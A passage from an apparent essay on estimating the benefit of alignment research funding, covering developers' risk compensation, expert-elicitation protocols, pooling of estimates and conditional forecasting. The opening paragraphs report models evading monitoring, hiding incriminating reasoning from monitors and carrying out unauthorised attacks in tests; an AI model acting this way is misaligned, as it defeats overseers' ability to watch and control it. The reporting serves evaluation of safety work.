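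Tests can also reassure a developer too much. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In one test, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Sol tried in 56% of runs. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors as one of its safeguards.

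The cancellation did not delay more capable models for long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the new model about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra in most tests, but better at evading monitoring in some. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at its High level for AI self-improvement. If alignment stays about the same while capability rises, the total risk probably rises too. The extra weeks may still have helped if safety researchers used them to learn something useful for later systems.

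Neither decision shows how large the effect is. To estimate that, an assessor would need to know what OpenAI would have released in September with its older safeguards, and in October without the tests. The company may also have been unusually cautious that month, after the Hugging Face break-in and another incident on 20 September. But the two decisions do weaken the objection that AI developers have no caution to relax because they aren't holding anything back.

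### What to ask developers

Developers already publish many test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and evading monitors, as well as outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research. To estimate risk compensation, an assessor also needs to know how such results affect decisions, and could ask a developer:

- What would you have released, and when, without this safeguard? Can we see the options that staff considered at the time?
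- Which test results would have stopped the release, and did you set those limits before you saw the results?
- Which more capable systems or features are ready but unreleased, and what is holding them back?
- After earlier safety improvements, what changed in your release dates, in who could use the system, and in what it could do without asking?
- Have you cut your own safety work on topics that outside researchers now cover?
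- What would lead you to lift the current restrictions? (OpenAI announced a separate product called GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to the company's news page, *Safety*, about two months after it restricted Astra's cyber features.)
- How many tasks do your systems carry out, and how many of them lead to a serious incident?

Institutions can use the answers to the last question to roughly estimate the offset, which is the share of the safety gain that the developer uses up. Suppose that a safeguard cuts serious incidents from 10 to 5 per million tasks, and that the developer then lets its system carry out 1.4 million tasks a month instead of 1 million. Incidents fall from 10 a month to 7, but they would have fallen to 5 if use had stayed the same. The extra use therefore cancels 2 of the 5 incidents a month that the safeguard would have prevented, an offset of 40%.

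That assumes the safeguard caused all the growth. If use would have reached 1.2 million anyway, there would have been 12 incidents without the safeguard and 6 with it. There were actually 7, so the added use offset only 1 of the 6 incidents the safeguard would have prevented, or 17%. An assessor who ignores ordinary growth will overestimate the offset.

A grant to a university doesn't oblige developers to answer a funder's questions, and a company has good reason to say it would have been just as careful without the safeguard. Documents written before a decision are better evidence than a manager's recollection. AISI tests some models before release and could ask for these documents at the same time.

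### The invented programme's offset

The assessor of the £20 million programme assumes that developers will use up 30% of its safety gain. This figure is invented, like the others. After the adjustment for additionality, the programme removed 0.5 basis points, so what remains is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 basis points

That is before subtracting spillovers. It raises the cost of each basis point from £40 million to £57 million.

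An offset of 30% could arise in two ways. If the method works, it removes 50 basis points of risk, and developers might add back 15 by releasing more capable systems. Or they might be careful when the method works but trust it too much when it doesn't. There is a 6% chance that they adopt a method that fails on the systems that matter. If their false confidence then adds 5 basis points of risk, the expected harm is 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 basis points, which is 30% of the gross benefit of 1 basis point.

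The assessor chose a smaller offset than any of the formulas earlier in this section would give, on the assumption that some developers are already releasing the most capable systems they can build. The method cuts the risk by a tenth if developers don't respond. If the benefit is −1/c, the mildest of the three cases, their extra risk-taking would cancel about half of that reduction, leaving the programme with a reduction of roughly 0.25 basis points. If the benefit is ln c, it would cancel the whole reduction.

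To reduce false confidence in the method, the funder could set aside part of the £20 million for an independent team to test it on each new generation of systems. The team would publish the cases where the method fails, so that developers know when to stop relying on it.

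## Collecting and combining expert estimates

For the invented programme, the assessor made up the 0.4 chance of adoption, the half-day of spillover and the 30% offset. For a real programme, the assessor would have to ask people who know the field, and asking them casually causes problems. In a meeting, people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. By email, two experts may give different numbers only because they read the question differently, without anyone noticing.

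Structured expert judgement means collecting and combining expert estimates under fixed rules designed to reduce bias. The established protocols differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and in how their answers are combined into a single estimate.

### Four protocols

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and SHELF is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed the classical model.

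| Step | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts answer a questionnaire in private and give reasons | Experts research the question and privately give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate | Experts privately give a range and the values that divide it into equally likely parts | Experts privately answer test questions as well as the real ones, with a range for each |
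| 2 | A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary | Experts see all the estimates and discuss them | A facilitator draws each answer as a probability curve, and the group discusses the curves | The assessor scores the test answers |
| 3 | Experts revise their answers in private, often more than once | Experts revise their answers in private, once | The group agrees on one curve that a rational, impartial observer might draw after hearing the discussion | Experts don't revise |
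| 4 | The coordinator reports the median or mean | The facilitator averages the revised answers | The agreed curve is the result | The assessor averages the real answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on the test |

Suppose two experts put the chance that developers adopt a method at 0.1 and 0.8, and only the first knows that developers settle their training methods six months before a run. Under IDEA or SHELF, the first expert will probably mention this in discussion, leading the second to lower their estimate. In a Delphi study, the second expert learns it only if the first writes it down and the second reads it, and in the classical model the second may never learn it.

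SHELF requires a single curve from the two experts even if they still disagree after talking. That is convenient for a funder who needs one number, but it can hide a disagreement the funder should know about. IDEA keeps the final answers separate until they are averaged, so it seems better for a small panel on alignment. Delphi suits a large panel spread across many countries. An assessor can also add the classical model's test questions to any of these three methods.

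### Giving more weight to experts who do well on a test

Experts answer about ten test questions, which Cooke calls seed questions (Cooke and Colson 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The questions come from the experts' own field, and the answers become known afterwards. One for an alignment panel might be "What percentage of forbidden requests will this developer's next model refuse?"

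For each question, experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 40, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 60.

The calibration score measures whether these percentages hold up. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the expert's range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The score is a p-value, according to *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, which describes how the model works in a study of an invasive fish. It is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentages were right. To calculate it, the assessor first works out

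D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up over the intervals. The score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D.

Two hypothetical experts each answer ten seed questions. For the cautious expert, one true answer falls below the range, four fall in each half of it and one falls above, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. For the confident expert, three fall below, two in each half and three above. Six of the ten true answers are therefore outside the range, and the score is 0.0018.

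Calibration alone would reward experts for giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. It is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of all plausible values that each interval covers. If answers between 0 and 100 are plausible, the cautious expert's 10, 50 and 90 score 0.037, and the confident expert's 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. (In practice, the assessor averages this score over all the questions.)

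An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. The product is about 0.03 for the cautious expert and 0.002 for the confident one, so the cautious expert gets 94% of the weight, despite an information score about thirty times lower. The model also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, which would probably exclude the confident expert. It sets the cut-off where the combined answer scores best on the seed questions.

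Performance weights seem to beat equal weights, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, and performance weights did better in all but one. But it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Researchers can rarely judge the weights on the questions the studies were really about, because the answers to those questions seldom become known.

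The next best test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and check them on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes how several researchers have tried this. When Colson and Cooke did it, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights and equal weights both beat relying on the single best expert, but performance weights no longer clearly beat equal ones. The test is somewhat unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for that question.

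Someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether an alignment method will work on systems that don't exist yet. The assessor could use performance weights for near-term questions, such as whether developers will try a prototype, and equal weights for more distant ones.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example of expert elicitation on AI. It describes a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings.

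Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address them.

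A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the average probabilities for the four risks that fell most:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 |
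| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 |

The last row doesn't show that alignment work removes 8 points of risk, or 800 basis points, mainly because the experts were not told what the mitigations were. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. One expert may have pictured a few more safety tests, and another a licence for every large model. The scenario had no budget either, so we can't tell how much of the 800 basis points, if any, a £20 million research programme might remove.

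The size of each fall also depends on where the risk started. A risk that starts at 7% can't fall by 8 points. The risk from dangerous capabilities fell by more points than the risk from misalignment, but both fell by a little under half. Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't show whether a risk fell more because it was easier to reduce or because it started higher.

The hypothetical funder also cannot use 17% as its baseline, because its definition of catastrophe requires about 80 million deaths worldwide. An AI failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count in the Delphi study but not in the funder's 5% figure.

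MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, concludes that risks this large require substantial mitigations. That may well be right, but the experts did not rate any particular mitigation, so the study doesn't help a funder choose one.

The study is more useful to an assessor as a lesson in writing questions. Saeri and colleagues first tried the survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. The draft counted losses of $10 billion as catastrophic, but the trial showed that this threshold was too low because some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year. Even after the trial, experts asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems could not agree on whose harm they were rating, so the researchers left those answers out of their charts.

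In a published example of the feedback experts receive between rounds, an AI-written summary appears above the experts' own comments on misalignment. Busy experts may read only the summary, so the assessor should have someone check that it represents minority views fairly.

### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked something closer to what a funder wants to know. They listed 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents rated two statements:

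- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for each area's promise, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

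| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
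| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Many areas received very few ratings. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its promise score would have dropped to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. Another 29 areas, including all those under privacy, fairness and accountability, had too few ratings for O'Brien and colleagues to rank them.

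The result for monitoring AI agents is more solid, since it had nine raters who largely agreed. The result for detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, which ranked sixth, is also more solid because it had 16 raters. Training methods, which the invented programme would work on, ranked lower. Of the 76 ranked areas, debate came 32nd and training on feedback from other AI systems came 69th, with ten raters each.

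O'Brien and colleagues present the results as a rough guide, and their list could help a funder decide where to look first. The scores are harder to use. An area with a promise score of 20 isn't twice as good as one with 10, because an expert who strongly agrees that research would "significantly" reduce risk could mean a cut of 1% or of 50%.

Multiplying the two statements also skips the steps between them, including adoption. Importance is about problems that researchers have already solved and developers have acted on, while tractability is about making some progress with $10 million.

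In the survey, 52 of the 53 respondents saw at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders. But respondents chose which areas to rate and were encouraged to stick to their own expertise, so many were probably rating their own work, which they were likely to see as important and tractable anyway.

### Letting experts say that an option does harm

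Neither study directly asked its experts whether an option could make things worse. Experts in the 2025 survey couldn't express this through their ratings either, because the lowest answer on importance was strong disagreement that the research would significantly reduce risk. An expert who thought an area was dangerous would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was useless.

At least one respondent had this kind of worry, commenting that the top-ranked area's safety benefits could be offset by the advances in dual-use capabilities that the research would make possible. The ranking does not reflect this concern, because all three people who rated the area's importance gave it the maximum.

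The Delphi experts gave separate probabilities for the two scenarios, so one who thought that mitigations would backfire could have given catastrophe a higher probability in the second scenario than in the first. But that would have been an odd answer about measures already described as "cost-effective". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine side effects.

An assessor can avoid this by asking for the harm separately. For the invented programme, the questions might be:

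1. What is the chance that this programme lowers the risk of catastrophe? If it does, by how many basis points?
2. What is the chance that it raises the risk? If it does, by how many basis points?
3. What would cause each of these?

The third question helps prevent double counting. If an expert has already allowed for developers releasing riskier systems, the assessor should not also subtract the 30% offset.

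### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose the assessor asks three experts how many basis points of risk the invented programme would remove, after allowing for what would have happened anyway but before subtracting any harm. They answer 0.1, 0.5 and 5. The pooled estimate depends heavily on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Calculation | Basis points removed | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
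| Median | The middle answer | 0.5 | £40m |
| Geometric mean | The cube root of 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 | 0.63 | £32m |
| Mean | (0.1 + 0.5 + 5) / 3 | 1.87 | £11m |

The mean makes the programme look almost four times as good as the median does, based on the same evidence. If the most optimistic expert had estimated 50 instead of 5, the mean would have risen to 16.9 and the geometric mean to 1.36, while the median would have stayed at 0.5.

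A good argument for the mean is that if the funder thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected reduction in risk is the average of the three answers. Leaving out the 5 would ignore a one-in-three chance of a large benefit. The drawback is that one careless or self-interested expert can decide the result. The median protects against that, but it also ignores an outlier who knows something the others don't. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, as these do, because it treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors.

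The geometric mean fails, however, when an expert gives a zero or a negative number. If the first expert had said that the programme would add 1 basis point of risk, the assessor could not sensibly calculate a geometric mean and might be tempted to drop that answer. The arithmetic mean would be 1.5 and the median still 0.5, and the funder could not see from either that a third of the panel expected harm. Any estimate of net harm should therefore appear beside the pooled figure.

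A pooled probability can hide disagreement among experts. The Delphi study's 9% for misalignment is a mean, which could result from everyone saying 9%, or from nine in ten saying 2% and the rest saying 72%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, so the actual panel may be closer to the second case.

The assessor should multiply each expert's probabilities together before combining estimates across experts. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a method is adopted at 80% and the chance that it then works at 10%, while another puts these at 10% and 80%. Both think there is an 8% chance that the method is adopted and works. If the assessor averages the experts' estimates for each step first, both averages are 45%, and multiplying them gives about 20%, which neither expert believes.

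Combining ranges requires similar care. If one expert expects a benefit between 0.1 and 0.3 basis points and another expects one between 4 and 6, averaging the endpoints gives a range of about 2 to 3, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each value instead keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

The assessor of the invented programme chose to use the median before seeing any answers, so the estimate stays at 0.5 basis points. The assessor also reports the estimates of 0.1 and 5 basis points. The lowest estimate, 0.1, is smaller than the 0.17 basis points of harm from spillovers, so if that expert is right, the programme does more harm than good.

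### Choosing the panel

People who work on alignment know most about whether a method is likely to succeed. They also apply for the grants, and many chose their careers because they believe this kind of research helps. Leaving them off a panel would lose a lot of knowledge, but if they were the only members, they would be judging how much money their own field deserves.

AI security has the same difficulty. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports which security work more than 20 leaders and experts thought most important and most cost-effective. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings.

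The paper discloses all this and says that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, also arranged for reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. They read the disclosure first, then judged whether the method could have favoured the companies involved and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This review is a much stronger safeguard than disclosure alone. But reviewers of a finished paper can't change who took part, and the leaders who did the ranking may have had interests of their own.

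An assessor can put different questions to different experts, depending on what each knows. Alignment researchers can estimate the chance of finding a usable method. Engineers who train AI systems know more about whether developers would adopt it, and people who study AI progress or investment know more about spillovers. The applicants can explain their plan and correct factual errors, but should not supply any of the estimates.

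The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves, and warn that those who did may be more worried about AI than their peers. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at leading AI companies, so the survey is a weak basis for judging what those companies will do. People who think alignment research is pointless seldom become specialists in it, so the assessor has to seek out informed critics such as Nielsen. Paying them would help. O'Brien and colleagues are considering payment to get more replies, and it might also attract people who have nothing else to gain from taking part.

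Even with a careful mix of experts, the funder's choice of whom to invite can determine the result. Suppose every alignment researcher thinks the programme would remove 2 basis points and every outsider thinks it would remove 0.1. A panel of eight researchers and four outsiders has a median of 2, while a panel of four researchers and eight outsiders has a median of 0.1. The funder should report the two groups' medians separately and ask each group what evidence would change its mind.

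## Forecasting risk with and without the intervention

A funder can describe a specific programme to forecasters, which neither the Delphi study nor the survey of research areas did, and ask them to estimate the same risk twice, once assuming the programme goes ahead and once assuming it doesn't. Each estimate is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of an outcome if a stated event or policy occurs.

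The forecasts already include the harms that forecasters expect the research to cause. A forecaster who expects it to speed up AI or make developers careless can give a higher risk estimate for the world with the programme than for the world without it.

### Writing the questions

For the invented £20 million programme, the questions might be:

1. Suppose the funder starts the programme described in the attached plan on 1 April 2027. What is the probability that an event caused by AI kills at least 1% of the world's population before 1 April 2037?
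2. Suppose the funder spends the £20 million on road repairs instead. What is the probability of the same event before the same date?
3. In each case, what is the probability that at least one of five named developers will be training its systems with a method of the kind described in the plan on 31 March 2032?

The comparison uses road repairs as the alternative because "without the programme" alone could mean many things, including a different alignment programme. The attached plan gives the budget, the researchers and what they will publish, so that all forecasters picture the same programme.

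Someone may have to decide whether AI caused the event. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute planned for a similar problem in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. If a disease killed at least 1,000 people and nobody was sure where it came from, a panel of experts would estimate the chance that it had escaped from a laboratory. An estimate of 30% would count as 0.3 of an event. A funder could treat a disaster with several possible causes in the same way.

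A more serious problem is that the first two questions require more precise opinions than almost anyone has. On the assessor's figures, the programme lowers the risk by less than half a basis point, net of its harms, so a forecaster who agreed with those figures would have to answer 5% and about 4.997%.

The third question is included because its answers with and without the programme should differ visibly. The assessor's figures imply an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4) that a developer is using the method by the date in the question if the programme goes ahead. Without the programme the chance is 2.4%, because there is only a 30% chance that a foundation would have paid the same team to do the work at the same time. If the date were three years later, another team's version might also be in use, which would raise the second figure to 5.6% and make the programme look less useful.

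Forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly estimated overall risks, so they had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Williams suggests asking future forecasters to estimate the risk under different policies, or asking them more short-term questions relevant to what a policy would achieve.

A good short-term question is one whose answer would change people's minds. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most.

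An assessor can test a candidate question by asking a forecaster to estimate the risk given each possible answer. Suppose the forecaster thinks a certain test result is as likely as not, and puts the ten-year risk at 4% if it happens and 6% if it doesn't. The result is worth waiting for, since it will move the estimate by one percentage point either way. If the forecaster says 5% in both cases, the result is no use as a guide to the risk. The two estimates also have to average out to the forecaster's overall estimate. Someone who says 5% overall, but 4% if the result happens and 4.5% if it doesn't, has made a mistake.

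### Scoring the answers

The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, their expected score worsens to 0.30.

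But the funder can only ever score one question in each pair, because if it starts the programme, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. Scoring the catastrophe questions is also nearly useless when the answers differ by so little. If no catastrophe happens by 2037, an answer of 5% scores 0.0025 and an answer of 4.997% scores 0.002497.

Some researchers are trying to build markets that pay forecasters without waiting for an outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets elicit truthful forecasts only if the traders have a common prior, meaning that they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. People who still say 20% and 0.12% after talking at length probably don't have a common prior. For now, the assessor can get scores only from the third question.

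### The 2025 biorisk study

The closest existing model for these questions comes from biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that an epidemic caused by people, deliberately or by accident, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that likelihood would change if AI had various capabilities, and if governments and companies took precautions.

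| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but precautions are in place | 0.4% |

Under the precautions, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. According to the median expert, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk in the influenza scenario (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

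The 0.4% and the 1.5% belong to different scenarios, so subtracting the first from the second would be wrong. The study's abstract gives both figures without mentioning influenza, so the mistake is easy to make.

One of the assumptions soon proved to be true already. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. If the experts' answers reflected their beliefs, their estimate of the risk for 2028 should have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

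A later FRI survey suggests that people did not react so strongly. After the o3 result was public, the median forecast among 77 forecasters for a very similar outcome was still 0.3%. The panels and wording differed a little, so the comparison is imperfect. Experts who were asked to imagine AI passing the test may have pictured a world in which AI had also advanced greatly in many other ways, and the real event may have seemed less dramatic.

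### Asking the same about alignment

A screening law either exists or doesn't, and people can read what it requires, whereas a research programme might produce nothing. An alignment study would therefore need one set of questions about paying for the research and another about developers using a finished method. Answers to the second set would be more comparable to the 0.4% in the biorisk study.

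The biorisk study also specified how much AI helps non-experts before asking about precautions. An alignment study could likewise ask forecasters to assume that AI systems can carry out month-long projects on their own by 2032, then estimate the risk with and without a method. This would keep disagreements about the pace of AI from dominating the answers, but it would also hide capability spillovers, which change how capable AI systems are, and risk compensation, which changes how freely developers use them. The assessor should ask the questions with and without the assumption and compare the answers.

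The same people need to forecast the risk both with and without the intervention. In FRI's later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at or below 0.005%, and another quarter put it at or above 1%. If different people had made the two forecasts, disagreement this large would have hidden the effect of almost any policy.

Disagreement about AI risk may be even larger, so it helps to ask what share of the risk a method would remove. Two people might agree that it would remove a tenth. That is 200 basis points for someone who starts from a risk of 20%, and 1.2 basis points for someone who starts from 0.12%.

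Some questions may be dangerous to discuss openly. The 2022 tournament left its questions about catastrophic pandemics out of the main discussion and asked them in a separate survey that collected no written reasons, because the reasons might have spread harmful ideas. Asking experts which failures an alignment method would miss could also spread harmful ideas.

### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

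Forecasters rarely see experimental results on the kind of harm they are predicting, but in 2025 some did. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn several tasks involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use AI models with their safety filters switched off as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The main result was based on three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

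Of the 77 people with AI, four completed all three tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 with only the internet, five did (6.6%).

Before anyone knew this, 77 forecasters had predicted the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians (superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions):

| Group | Number | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
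|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but forecast least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. This is some evidence that the superforecasters were better at this kind of forecasting, but it isn't a good enough reason for an assessor to drop virologists from a panel.

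The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. Their predicted success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. They also expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the trial's numbers rules out a rise much above 6.

They were less clearly wrong about the ratio. A rise from 12% to 27% means that AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.25, and the trial was too small to rule that out. Its 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even though they didn't finish more often. An alignment funder would face the same problem if it tracked an event that almost never happens, because even a useful programme might not noticeably change how often it happens.

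Hong and colleagues had made a similar mistake, despite running pilot tests. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They also cite evidence from social science that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of the treatments they are asked about. An alignment programme is a treatment of this kind, so an assessor has some reason to lower forecasts of its benefits slightly.

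After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts by then, which may account for part of the change.

Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. The real trial's result had been about as surprising in the opposite direction, but the median moved by only a third. The forecasters may have discounted that result because it rested on nine successes, which would be sensible. An assessor can still use this method to ask people in advance how much a result would change their estimates, then compare their answers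 with how much their estimates change when the result arrives.

### AI benchmarks, where forecasters were too cautious

Forecasters' record on benchmarks suggests that they underestimate AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four AI results, all of which exceeded expectations. Three were on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across the four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

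The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI benchmarks and apparently better on the laboratory trial. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat assuming that the trend would continue.

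Forecasters may underestimate what an AI system can do in a test and overestimate how much it changes what people do, which would explain both errors. If so, they may be too pessimistic about whether a new alignment method will pass its tests, and too optimistic about whether developers will change their training because of it. However, one trial and four benchmark results are not much evidence on which to base a correction. The assessor could look up the current trend for each indicator and ask anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why.

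This record is little help in judging who is right about catastrophe. People's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In the survey linked to the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, not far from the overall median of 0.3%.

AI systems could now answer hundreds of question pairs cheaply, and FutureSearch has already used an AI system to compare several levels of funding. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes doubts about simulated experts among some participants but also a strong desire to test them. Checking the simulated experts' estimates against real outcomes is an unsolved problem. Comparing those estimates with human experts' estimates is a poor substitute because the human experts disagree so much.

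### When a correct forecast gives the wrong advice

Suppose every forecaster is perfectly accurate. The difference between the two conditional forecasts may still not be the effect of the programme.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, a dangerous one with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a safe one with a 2% risk. A large alignment fund would cut the risk by a fifth in either world. Governments can partly tell which world they are in, so the chance that they create the fund is 80% in the dangerous world and 20% in the safe one.

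| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the fund | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the fund | 16% | 1.6% |
| Chance that governments create the fund | 80% | 20% |

If we hear that the fund exists, there is an 80% chance that we are in the dangerous world. The risk is then:

(0.8 × 16%) + (0.2 × 1.6%) = 13.1%

If we hear that it doesn't exist, there is only a 20% chance that we are in the dangerous world:

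(0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 5.6%

Creating the fund everywhere would lower the average risk from 11% to 8.8%, even though the two forecasts, both correct, together seem to show that it more than doubles the risk. The comparison is confounded because how dangerous the world is affects both the risk and the decision to create the fund.

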